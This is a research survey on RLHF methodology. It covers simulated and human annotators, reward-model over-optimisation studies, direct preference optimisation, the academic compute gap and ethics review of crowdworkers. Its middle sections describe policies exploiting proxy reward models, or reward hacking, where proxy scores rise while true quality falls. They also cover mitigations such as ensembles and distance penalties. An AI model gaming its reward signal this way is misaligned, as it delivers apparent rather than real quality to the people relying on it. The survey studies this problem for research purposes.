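Muslimani and Taylor tested their method, which pretrains a reward model on poor behaviour that is all labelled as bad, both in simulation and with people. The simulated tests covered nine tasks, some of them hard. For the test with people, they chose two easy tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, because a program can learn these from 40 or 48 preferences. They wanted to limit the demands on participants' time, but sessions still took between an hour and an hour and a half. In some of the simulated experiments, the teacher gave 1,000 preferences. At the participants' pace, that would take one person at least ten hours.

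Their method beat the standard one on both tasks, and on the cart task it did about equally well with human and simulated teachers. The researchers also report no significant differences between groups of participants. But 12 of the 16 participants worked in AI or machine learning, and only seven tried the pendulum task. On that task, policies trained by computer scientists averaged 642, while those trained by the other participants averaged 328. That gap could matter a great deal, but seven people are too few to tell whether it was due to chance (p = 0.23).

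Small samples are also normal among studies that do use people. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 papers on robots that work alongside humans. It lists ten as pilot studies with fewer than 25 participants and only five as larger. Even the larger studies didn't recruit the kinds of people who would eventually use the robots. The review excluded papers without real participants, so it can't show how common simulation is.

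Other recent samples are even smaller. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* studied eight people, and Qian and colleagues tested their conversational models with five doctoral students.

### Do the results carry over to people?

The most careful comparison is Apple's *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024), in which a simulated two-legged robot learned to stand, walk and run. One set of policies learned from a scripted teacher and another from the majority vote of 50 people on each pair of clips. Feedback came in ten rounds, the last at training step 190,000 of 500,000. The scores below are fractions of what a policy achieved when trained directly on the true reward.

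| Stage of training | Feedback from | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the last round | People | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Up to the last round | Scripted teacher | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| After the last round | People | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| After the last round | Scripted teacher | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

For more than a third of training, who gave the feedback made almost no difference. After that, the policies trained by the scripted teacher performed better, especially at standing. Metcalf and colleagues think people struggle once the robot is nearly right because the clips look too much alike. The scripted teacher can still detect a difference of a fraction of a point.

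In a separate test of only the first round, when the robot was mostly flailing, the crowd's labels produced better policies than the scripted teacher's on all three tasks. Researchers who rely on a simulation can therefore underrate human labels early in training and overrate them later. An algorithm designed for the last stage of training would look better in tests with a scripted teacher than in use with people.

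The comparison favours the scripted teacher in one way, because Metcalf and colleagues scored every policy with the same reward function that the teacher used for its judgements. If people had a slightly different idea of good standing, their policies would score lower for following it. That probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since the policy that people trained to walk ran instead, with both feet off the ground. However, a majority vote of 50 people hides individual inconsistency, so a project with one annotator per clip would probably see a larger gap.

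Older results from video games are similar. On most games in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, feedback from contractors worked as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. The exception was Q*bert, where the program trained on human feedback never got past the first level. The researchers suggest that short clips of that game are confusing.

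Ratings on a scale give people more ways to differ from a simulated annotator. For its simulated ratings, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* divided the true reward into fixed bands and took equally many clips from each. Human participants could choose their own scale and used between 4 and 12 levels. Some put only one clip in a level, and many gave different ratings to clips with almost the same true reward. Policies trained on their ratings were still only slightly worse than those trained on simulated ratings.

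The small gap is encouraging, but it may be due to the algorithm, which uses only the order of the levels. It therefore doesn't matter much whether someone's "7" is close to their "8". The algorithm it outperformed also needs the boundaries between levels, so this result is weak evidence that the gap would be small for other algorithms.

People also bring assumptions that no reward function contains. The human study in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that people's preferences depend on what they believe the program can do, and that simple interventions can change those beliefs. Someone who doubts that a robot can recover from a stumble might prefer a slow walk to a fast one, whereas a scripted teacher would count only the distance covered.

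The evidence is thinner for language models standing in for users. Qian and colleagues had their five students replace the simulated user in a guessing game with 41 rounds. Their two models had solved 25 and 23 rounds with the simulated user, and both solved 32 with the students. The simulated user mostly replied "yes", "no" or "maybe", while the students treated the game as a joint effort and dropped hints, despite instructions not to give the answer away. The higher scores show that the simulation was wrong about how people behave, in a direction its designers had not expected. They don't show that the models were better than they had seemed, because the students were helping.

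### What a simulation leaves out

*On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, by Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, lists human behaviours that are missing when a program gives the judgements. People tire, get distracted and misunderstand the task. They also get better at it, since someone who had never seen the robot before the study has watched hundreds of clips by the end. Some people answer in seconds and others take minutes, and in one early experiment a single annotator who fell behind schedule disrupted the training.

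In principle, a programmer could add any of these to a scripted teacher. Fatigue, for example, could be an error rate that climbs from 5% to 20% over an hour. But somebody would first have to measure how fast the rate really climbs, and in 2023 Kaufmann and colleagues knew of no study that had tried to quantify fatigue in this setting. Studies with people don't necessarily fill the gap. Muslimani and Taylor picked their tasks so that participants could finish quickly, which kept the effects of long sessions out of the data.

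Changes of mind raise a similar difficulty. Someone who has only seen a robot fall over may call a clumsy step "good", then call it "poor" an hour later. The algorithm in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* allows for this by merging the lowest rating levels as the robot improves. But the researchers decided when the standards would shift in the simulated experiments. Participants in the human study rated a fixed set of clips, so they didn't watch a robot improve, which could have shifted their standards.

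A scripted teacher also gives feedback only when the program requests it. Coroiu and colleagues ran a virtual-reality experiment, with a robot moving around people, to test whether that matters. Some participants gave feedback when the system requested it, and others whenever they wanted. Volunteered feedback was a better guide to how safe participants had felt. A simulated annotator doesn't feel alarm, so this question can't arise in a study without human participants.

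### Cost, time and ethics review

Researchers usually cite cost or effort as their reason for simulating annotators. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022), for example, uses synthetic labels because "running experiments with people is costly", and calls this the standard approach. In AlpacaFarm, collecting training data from crowdworkers was a one-time cost of $3,000, but having people evaluate a single model cost another $242, compared with about $10 for simulated judges. At these prices, a student testing 50 variants of an algorithm would pay about $12,000 for human evaluation, or $500 for simulated evaluation.

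Time is an even stronger reason. Muslimani and Taylor's main simulated experiment compared four algorithms with and without their method on nine tasks, repeating each combination five times, for a total of 360 training runs. In their human study, each run took at least half an hour of a person's time, even on easy tasks. At that rate, running the simulated experiment with people would have taken 180 hours, and the harder tasks would have added far more. A three-month thesis could not include that, and few doctoral students would want to attempt it.

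Neither reason explains why about half of the surveyed studies had no human test even at the end. A final comparison with ten or twenty volunteers costs a few hundred dollars and takes a couple of weeks. Publication norms are a better explanation, because authors could evidently publish without a human test.

Companies also simulate people, sometimes because using real ones would take too long whatever the budget. If a person took ten seconds over each of the four million replies in Qian and colleagues' training run, the work would take more than 10,000 hours, or over five years full-time. Even a commercial language model was too expensive at that volume, so they used a free one. But their test with real users was also small, with five unpaid students, and Salesforce could have afforded more participants. The Apple study is evidence that a company can pay for human judgements on a large scale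 when they are the point of the research. It used roughly 300,000 judgements, which would cost $90,000 at AlpacaFarm's rate of 30 cents each, though short clips are probably cheaper to judge than text.

There is much less evidence that ethics review pushes researchers towards simulation. The explanations above mention cost, effort and speed, but not ethics boards, and Muslimani and Taylor obtained approval for their study. But simulation avoids the paperwork, and researchers might not think to mention that in a paper. Privacy rules had a more visible effect on AlpacaFarm. Its developers had questions from real users of an earlier demonstration but could not release them, so they assembled 805 substitutes from public datasets. They checked these against 200 of the real questions and found that models scored very similarly on both.

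Besides saving money, a scripted teacher lets researchers score a policy exactly against a known reward function. Lee and colleagues point out that nobody has access to a real person's reward function, so researchers can't score a policy exactly against what that person wanted. This would be true even with free participants and unlimited time. Kaufmann and colleagues want many more studies with people, but they still recommend synthetic feedback as a core part of any evaluation.

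## Reward models studied on small compute budgets

Measuring reward over-optimisation with human annotators is expensive, because researchers have to keep collecting judgements throughout training to find when quality starts to fall. The best-known experiment on the problem used a reward model in place of annotators, even though a company ran it.

### OpenAI's gold reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT as a "gold" model, treating its scores as the truth. It had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. A policy generated two answers to each prompt, and the researchers marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They made 100,000 of these comparisons, kept a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train smaller reward models with 3 million to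 3 billion parameters.

These smaller models, or proxies, learned the gold model's preferences imperfectly, much as an ordinary reward model learns people's. The researchers then optimised a policy against each proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers were really improving.

They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm at the time. The other was best-of-*n* sampling, in which the policy writes *n* answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-*n* changes no model, but choosing among more answers still moves the output further from what the policy would normally write. The distance is

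$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Choosing from 1,000 answers gives a distance of about 5.9 nats, and choosing from 60,000 gives about 10.

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed a simple curve for each method. With *d* as the square root of the distance, the curves are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

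Here *R* is the improvement over the starting policy. The constants α and β differ between methods and proxies, and this β is unrelated to the β for annotators' reliability. Roughly, α measures how quickly optimisation improves the answers, and β measures how strongly the proxy's errors reduce their quality.

Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.25. These values are only for illustration, but they show the shape of the best-of-*n* curve.

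| Answers per prompt | Distance in nats | *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Quality peaks at 147 answers. Generating 400 times as many would lose a third of the gain, even as the proxy's score kept rising. The peak is at *d* = α/2β, so a proxy with the same α and half the β would peak at twice the *d*, with a gold score of 2 instead of 1.

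The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula when they had data only up to 1,000 answers, and it still fitted when they tested it at 60,000. β fell smoothly as the proxy reward models grew, so larger proxies tolerated more optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Policy size hardly affected over-optimisation, though the researchers tried only two sizes.

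They attribute the fall in quality mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy would keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer improved the answer.

One prompt in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of ten answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100, about a tornado full of debris, had a higher proxy score (0.90) but a lower gold score (−0.34), which the experiment defines as over-optimisation. The best of 30,000, about a pothole that damages passing vehicles, had higher proxy and gold scores than "A sponge".

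Most people would presumably choose the sponge. The experiment can't detect an error like this, because the gold score is correct by definition. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their main limitation is being unable to measure any gap between the labels and what people want.

### Five reward models instead of one

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment at the University of Cambridge and University College London to find out whether an ensemble of reward models would be harder to exploit than a single one. They used openly available models. The gold model, from AlpacaFarm, had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 1.4 billion, and the proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion.

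They trained five proxies on the same 46,000 comparisons, changing only the random starting values of the last layer and the order of the data. They then combined the five scores by taking the mean, by taking the lowest, or by subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the mean:

$$R = \text{mean} - \lambda \times \text{variance}$$

Suppose all five proxies give one answer a score of 2, while four give another answer 1 and the fifth gives it 8. The second answer has the higher mean, 2.4 to 2, because of one proxy's high score. The first has the higher minimum, 2 to 1. With λ = 0.5, the disagreement penalty reduces the second answer's score to −1.5 and leaves the first's at 2, so the first again ranks higher.

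Coste and colleagues trained proxies both on correct labels and on data with 25% of the labels reversed to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-*n* sampling and reversed labels, the ensembles' gold scores were up to about 75% higher than the average for single proxies (70% in the paper's abstract). With correct labels, the gain was about 30%. Taking the mean still led to over-optimisation when labels were reversed, but the two more cautious methods prevented it.

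A percentage gain in reward is hard to interpret because reward scores have no natural zero. The researchers also compared the final answers prompt by prompt. In the condition behind the 75% figure, which used reversed labels and 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles' answers had the higher gold score only about 58% of the time, where 50% would be a tie. With the largest proxies, answers produced with the disagreement penalty had the higher gold score in 74% of comparisons.

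In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced over-optimisation, but removing it completely also required a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a single proxy, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, and the policy improved noticeably less. Gao and colleagues had found that such a penalty helped no more than stopping training early, but warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

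In the university study, Coste and colleagues stopped at 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts for lack of compute. Generating and scoring these answers took about 700 hours on an A100, a graphics processor (GPU) for data centres. At the same rate, OpenAI's 60,000 answers per prompt would have taken 3,360 hours, which on four processors is 35 days instead of seven. With 12,500 answers per prompt, Coste and colleagues found over-optimisation hard to observe when all the labels were correct. The reversed labels made the simulation more realistic and also made over-optimisation visible with the computing time available.

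Compute costs were also a reason to study ensembles. A larger reward model would also have reduced over-optimisation, but Coste and colleagues point out that it requires expensive pretraining, whereas an ensemble requires only fine-tuning several copies of an existing model.

An ensemble can't correct an error that all its members share. Coste and colleagues' five proxies started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same comparisons, so all of them could overvalue long answers without disagreeing. Eisenstein and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion than Coste and colleagues in a 2023 paper subtitled "reward model ensembles mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

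*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduced the computation the method required by attaching three scoring layers to a single shared model. It too relied on small models, with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. Coste and colleagues had reported a noticeable gap between three and four models and little difference between four and five, but the 2024 paper cites them as finding no gain from a fourth or fifth model and gives this as the reason for stopping at three layers.

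Coste and colleagues presented the ensemble study in 2023 at a workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It may have begun as a student project, but they don't describe it as a thesis, and there seems to be no public record of one. The study is therefore an example of university research with limited compute, but not evidence of how thesis deadlines affect research.

### The price of labels

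Neither study collected new human judgements. Gao and colleagues, working at OpenAI, say they avoided them because human labels are expensive. Differences between models can be small, so each measurement needs many judgements, and fitting a curve takes many measurements. A shortage of compute can't explain OpenAI's choice, since it had much more than any university group, and it had already employed annotators for InstructGPT.

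Estimating how often people prefer one model to another, to within one percentage point, takes about 9,600 comparisons. At AlpacaFarm's 30 cents per comparison, each point on the curve would cost about $2,900, and ten curves with 20 points each would cost $576,000. OpenAI could have afforded this, but a reward model replaced the human raters at almost no cost.

Human annotators would probably have cost Coste and colleagues more than computing did. At 30 cents each, labels for 46,000 comparisons would cost $13,800. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that reserving eight A100s from Amazon for five years costs about $650,000, or $1.86 per processor-hour. At that price, the 700-hour sampling job would cost about $1,300. The whole project used more computing time than that, but human evaluation of the finished policies would also have added to the annotation cost.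 Free compute would have let the researchers sample more answers, but they would still have needed money for annotators.

Anthropic kept the measurement closer to human judgements without hiring more people to provide them. Lambert describes in his course slides how the company split its existing preference data in half in 2022 and trained a separate 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half. It then optimised a policy against one model and scored the answers with both. When the first model's score keeps rising and the second's doesn't, the policy is probably exploiting errors specific to the first.

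Few universities could train reward models that large, but a student could use the same design with small models and a public dataset. This design would still miss any errors that both reward models shared, and someone would have to show the final answers to people to find them.

### Direct preference optimisation

A tight compute budget can also make a simpler method attractive. Ordinary RLHF involves training a separate reward model and having the policy generate new answers throughout training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Stanford, showed that both steps could be avoided with DPO, which trains the policy directly on a fixed set of comparisons.

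The derivation starts from the usual objective, which is to maximise the expected reward minus τ times the distance from the starting model. For a given reward *r*, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\tau}$$

This policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward. Dividing by *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to one. If τ is 1 and the starting model gives equal probability to two answers with rewards of 1 and 0, the best policy gives them probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27.

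To see why this policy is the best, rewrite the objective for one prompt as

$$\tau \log Z(x) - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Only the second term depends on the policy π. The distance is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*.

Nobody can use this formula directly, because *Z*(*x*) is a sum over every answer the model could possibly write. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

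$$r(x,y) = \tau \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \tau \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same *Z*(*x*) term, so it cancels. What remains is a prediction of the annotator's choice that depends only on the policy and the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues replace π* with the policy in training, π<sub>θ</sub>, and adjust it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The quantity they minimise is

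$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\tau \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \tau \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here *y*<sub>w</sub> is the answer the annotator preferred, *y*<sub>l</sub> is the rejected one, and σ(*z*) is 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−z</sup>). Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with the strongest corrections on pairs the policy has in the wrong order. The method still relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, so it can't distinguish a divided public from careless annotators any better than a reward model can.

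Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, its summaries of forum posts beat the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. In a direct comparison, volunteers preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. The researchers had too few volunteers to collect multiple judgements per pair for every comparison.

The savings were in computing and engineering. The Stanford group used human preference data that companies had already paid for, including 170,000 dialogues from Anthropic and a set of judgements of summaries from OpenAI. University researchers could improve how models learn from these judgements without asking whether the judgements were good.

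Rafailov and colleagues, who developed DPO at Stanford, criticise reinforcement learning as complex, unstable and computationally demanding, but they don't report being short of compute. A Stanford research centre supplied part of their compute. The idea that scarce compute led them to invent DPO is therefore an inference. Researchers with plenty of processors would also have had reasons to want a simpler method.

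Meta used DPO in 2024 to train its Llama 3 models, which have up to 405 billion parameters. Meta reported that at large scale DPO needed less compute than PPO and performed better. The French company Mistral also used DPO for the instruction-following version of Mixtral. Many companies publish little about their training, so the full extent of adoption is unknown.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, and Rafailov and colleagues left open whether it could still over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) showed that it does. The curve Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning also fitted DPO and similar methods well, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

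### How large the compute gap is

Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, analysed 650 notable models and counted a model as large if its compute was in the top quarter for its time. Academic laboratories produced about 65% of the large models in the early 2010s but only about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams entirely from industry produced about 81%. Of the 23 models with over a billion parameters released that year, 16 came from industrial laboratories alone and one came from universities alone.

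These figures mostly concern training models from scratch, which research on feedback rarely requires. Coste and colleagues fine-tuned open models instead. Besiroglu and colleagues found that academic researchers in general have also shifted towards using pretrained models from industry. They also compared the hardware used in 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021. Teams with industry authors used hardware about five times as powerful as academic teams did, but some had no more computing power than academics.

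More recent evidence suggests that the gap is widening. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 50 leading institutions and estimated that computing capacity grows by about 18% a year at universities, compared with 43% at national laboratories and 78% in industry. If those rates held for five years, university capacity would roughly double while industry's grew eighteenfold. The estimates cover whole institutions, so they don't show how much computing a single student can use.

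In April 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions about their resources for individual projects. Researchers typically had one to eight GPUs for days at a time, and some had them for weeks. Coste and colleagues' 700-hour job would take four GPUs about a week, so it was demanding but feasible for a university project. Most respondents (85%) had no budget for renting cloud computers, and some waited two or three days for a free processor. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing clusters at three out of five or lower.

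Khandelwal and colleagues found respondents by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic chat groups, which may have attracted people with complaints. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024), a much larger survey of more than 500 AI researchers, found instead that they were more concerned about shortages of talent and data than of compute. Academics and industry researchers gave similar answers. People who already used a lot of compute were the exception, and they wanted more.

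The survey is good evidence that compute is not the main obstacle for everyone. Compute may still affect which questions people choose, because those who long ago settled on questions that suit small models may no longer feel a shortage. The concern about data also fits the rough prices above, at which labels for the ensemble study would have cost about ten times as much as its largest reported sampling job. But "data" covers much more than human judgements, so the survey supports this point only weakly.

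### Retests on larger models

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), from MIT, is the newest retest of OpenAI's design. It used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, about twelve times the size of OpenAI's, but its proxies were not much larger than the earlier ones.

| | Gao and colleagues | Coste and colleagues | Aouad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
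| Gold model | 6 billion | 7 billion | 70 billion |
| Proxies | 3 million to 3 billion | 7 million to 1.3 billion | 0.6 to 4 billion |
| Policy | 1.2 and 6 billion | 1.4 billion | 4 billion |
| Comparisons | 100,000 | 46,000 | Up to 300,000 |
| Most answers per prompt | 60,000 | 12,500 | 8,192 |
| Wrong labels | None | None or 25% | None or 34% |
| New human judgements | None | None | None |

Gao and colleagues had found that more comparisons helped, but they had no clear formula for how much. Aouad and colleagues derived one. With *M* comparisons and a permitted distance of *K* nats from the starting model, the achievable improvement grows roughly in proportion to

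$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

The smaller of the two, the number of comparisons or the distance the policy may move, sets the limit. Letting the policy move further when there are few comparisons gains nothing and risks over-optimisation, and extra comparisons don't help when the permitted distance is small. The researchers proved that, in a simplified model, no method could do fundamentally better.

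Additional comparisons therefore bring rapidly diminishing returns. Under the idealised formula, increasing *M* from 600 to 300,000 raises the improvement by only about 40%, and doubling it from there adds less than 3%. When labels were correct, the predicted dependence on *M* explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the experiments. With the smallest proxy, the data couldn't distinguish this formula from one that uses log *M* without the square root.

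Aouad and colleagues describe their design as "a real-world annotation setup", but the 70-billion-parameter model supplied all the labels. They selected or reweighted answers written by an existing model rather than training a policy. They list human preferences and policy training as future work.

Other findings have had less testing at scale. Gao and colleagues predicted that retraining the reward model on fresh feedback would reduce over-optimisation, and left the prediction for others to check. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, at University College London and the UK AI Security Institute, studied this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). Kirk had also worked on the ensemble study. There seems to be no published test of ensembles since 2025 on models as large as those that companies sell, although companies may have run one privately.

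The MIT researchers had their 70-billion-parameter gold model score about 1.6 million answers. In an earlier study, Coste and colleagues had a model a tenth of that size score 12.5 million, so the two scoring jobs needed roughly similar amounts of compute. Both studies used models in place of human judges, and it is still unknown whether the curves hold for human judgements.

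## When paid annotators count as research subjects

Researchers often pay annotators on crowdsourcing websites for their judgements. Researchers at a US university have to establish whether these annotators are hired workers or research subjects. Only research on human subjects needs ethics review, so the answer affects how soon a study can start and what it can include.

### Information from people and information about them

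The Common Rule, the main US regulation on research with people, defines a human subject as a living person "about whom" a researcher either obtains information by interacting with the person and then uses or analyses it, or handles private information that identifies the person. Kaushik, Lipton and London (2023), in *Resolving the Human-subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, explain that the word "about" is hard to apply in machine learning because every annotator supplies information, but often about something other than themselves.

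An annotator who labels a photo "cat" supplies information about the photo. The researchers may hold the annotator's payment details, but they don't analyse those details to answer the research question. On a strict reading of the rule, this annotator is not a research subject.

Choosing the better of two chatbot answers is harder to classify. The choice is evidence about both the answers and the annotator's taste, and perhaps the annotator's politics if the answers are political. Universities also define human subjects research differently. Whittier College tells researchers that interviews about things or products, such as campus cafeteria menus, may not count. Loyola University counts any study that surveys, interviews or observes people and leads to a publication. The same comparisons could therefore need review at Loyola but not at Whittier.

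In a study of how tiredness changes annotators' choices, the annotators are clearly subjects, because the researchers analyse their behaviour to learn about people in general. By the same test, Kompatscher's participants would have been subjects too, because he wanted to know how people performed with each interface.

Kaushik and colleagues regard ordinary annotation as work. Researchers often label small datasets themselves, and nobody thinks they are experimenting on themselves when they do. The task is the same when a crowdworker does it, so the crowdworker is assisting the research team rather than serving as a research subject. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* fits this description well, since an author did the contractors' job on two tasks.

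The argument depends on the researcher being able to stand in for the annotator. A researcher can do this when annotators extend the designers' views to new cases, which is one of the purposes Coyne distinguishes, but not when annotators are supposed to represent the public, because a researcher's own choices can't show what the public wants. Comparisons collected to learn what the public wants are closer to an opinion survey.

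Shmueli, Fell and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beyond Fair Pay* that more cases need review. Amazon Mechanical Turk gives every worker a permanent ID linked to their name, email address and bank account. Researchers who store these IDs hold identifiable private information, so Shmueli and colleagues think even image labelling then needs an initial review. They call some cases a grey area and worry about the effects of a blanket rule, although Kaushik and colleagues cite them as suggesting that all crowdworkers are subjects.

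Shmueli and colleagues found 703 papers using crowdworkers at three leading language-technology conferences from 2015 to 2020. Only 14 (2%) mentioned ethics review or an exemption from it, while 122 discussed pay. Some authors may not have reported a review, and some studies didn't need one, so the count doesn't show that 98% of the studies went without review. But it gives little reason to think that most authors considered ethics review.

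Training probably contributed. Shmueli and colleagues quote 2020 course slides from Carnegie Mellon University stating that paid labelling didn't require approval. In a longer version of their paper, Kaushik and colleagues note that human–computer interaction researchers commonly seek review before collecting annotators' judgements. Researchers in that field study users more often, which explains some of the difference, but the same rule applies to both fields.

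### Splitting a study in two

The Common Rule covers researchers who obtain information by interacting with people and also use or analyse it. Kaushik and colleagues describe a gap in which work that would need review if one team did both may not need it if two teams split the work. Several groups hired crowdworkers to write questions and other texts, then released the results with anonymous codes in place of the workers' IDs. They didn't analyse the workers, so they may not have needed review. Another team later used such codes to train models that predicted which worker had written a text. This team studied the workers but never interacted with them and had no information that identified them, so it may not have needed review either.

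A team could also exploit the gap by filing its data collection and analysis as two separate studies. Kaushik and colleagues propose adding the word "releases" to the rule, so that a team would need review before publishing data that others could use to study the annotators. They also want boards to consider a series of related studies together, to stop teams from splitting their work. This is hard in machine learning, where researchers often think of their questions after collecting the data.

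The gap could make some feedback questions easier to study. Mechanical Turk records how long each worker spends on each task. If a preference dataset included those times and an anonymous code for each annotator, a student could look for signs of tiredness without recruiting anyone or, perhaps, applying to a review board. But the student couldn't control how long people worked, and tiredness would be hard to separate from growing familiarity with the task. Anonymity would protect the annotators from exposure but give them no say in whether someone studied them.

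### Exempt, expedited and full-board review

US universities review studies in three ways. Exempt studies carry little risk and fit a category listed in the regulation. Expedited review is for other studies with no more than minimal risk, meaning no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine psychological tests. The full review board considers the rest. Researchers can't declare their own studies exempt. They have to describe them to the board or another designated official and wait for a decision.

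The most relevant category for experiments on feedback is "benign behavioral interventions". According to the University of Pittsburgh's *Exempt Criteria 45 CFR 46.104(d)(3)*, which reproduces the regulation, participants must be adults who agree in advance. The intervention must be brief, harmless and painless, and researchers must have no reason to expect that participants will find it offensive or embarrassing. Playing an online game is one of the regulation's examples. Researchers can deceive participants about the study's nature or purpose only if the participants agree beforehand to being misled or kept unaware of it.

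The regulation doesn't define "brief". In 2017, an advisory committee to HHS, the US health department, recommended a limit of a few hours on a single day. The limit applies only to the intervention, so researchers can continue collecting data afterwards.

The committee used invented studies to show the limits of the exemption. A study that plays evening music in a nursing home for two weeks is harmless but not brief, so it isn't exempt. An experiment on restaurant tipping can be exempt even if the diners don't know its subject, as long as they agree to learn some details only at the end. A study in which a simulated dating app rejects every student isn't exempt, even with a similar warning, because many students would feel humiliated.

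By these standards, a one-afternoon study of annotator fatigue could be exempt, because the committee counts boredom and the stress of a timed task as mild discomfort. The researchers could also film annotators' eye movements, but measuring their pulse with a wristband would rule out the exemption. The review rules are therefore a poor explanation for the lack of studies measuring fatigue.

| Study design | Likely route | Reason |
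|---|---|---|
| Adults compare harmless answers for an hour | Exempt | Brief and benign |
| Adults see some false answers, having agreed to incomplete information about the study | Exempt, if the answers are harmless | They accepted the deception in advance |
| Adults see some false answers without any such agreement | Expedited or full-board | Deception without advance agreement |
| Adults use an experimental chatbot every day for a month | Usually expedited | Not brief |
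| Annotators read violent or hateful text | Expedited or full-board, depending on the risk | Likely to distress some people |
| Teenagers compare answers | Expedited or full-board | The exemption covers only adults |

Researchers can still run studies that don't qualify for the exemption, but these studies need a fuller application and usually a longer wait. Month-long chatbot trials have passed review.

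### How long review takes

In 2022, the median wait was 10 days for exempt studies, 18 for expedited review and 42 for full-board review. These figures come from AAHRPP, the US body that accredits universities' review programmes. Indiana University's *Research Compliance Activity and Turn-Around-Time (TAT) Summary Report* (2025) lists them beside the university's own.

Waits at other universities vary widely. The best guide for feedback research is probably the University of Michigan's *U-M HRPP Metrics* (2025), which has separate figures for the health and behavioural sciences board. Boston University's *IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction* (2026), Mount Sinai's *Q1 January to March 2025 Quarterly Report* (2025) and UT Southwestern's figures cover medical campuses, where studies are often more complicated.

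| Institution | Period | Exempt (median days) | Expedited (median days) | Full-board (median days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAHRPP members | 2022 | 10 | 18 | 42 |
| Indiana University | July 2024 to March 2025, by quarter | 9–13 | 17–22.5 | 14–39 |
| University of Michigan | July 2024 to June 2025 | 10.5 | 33 | 55 |
| Boston University | Third quarter of 2026 | 7 | 5 | 22 |
| UT Southwestern | December 2023 to December 2024, by month | 9–25 | 24–51 | 38–85 |
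| Mount Sinai | January to March 2025 | – | 47 | 71 |

The AAHRPP medians would take up the following shares of a thesis.

| Route | Median wait | Share of a three-month thesis | Share of a six-month thesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt | 10 days | 11% | 5% |
| Expedited | 18 days | 20% | 10% |
| Full-board | 42 days | 46% | 23% |

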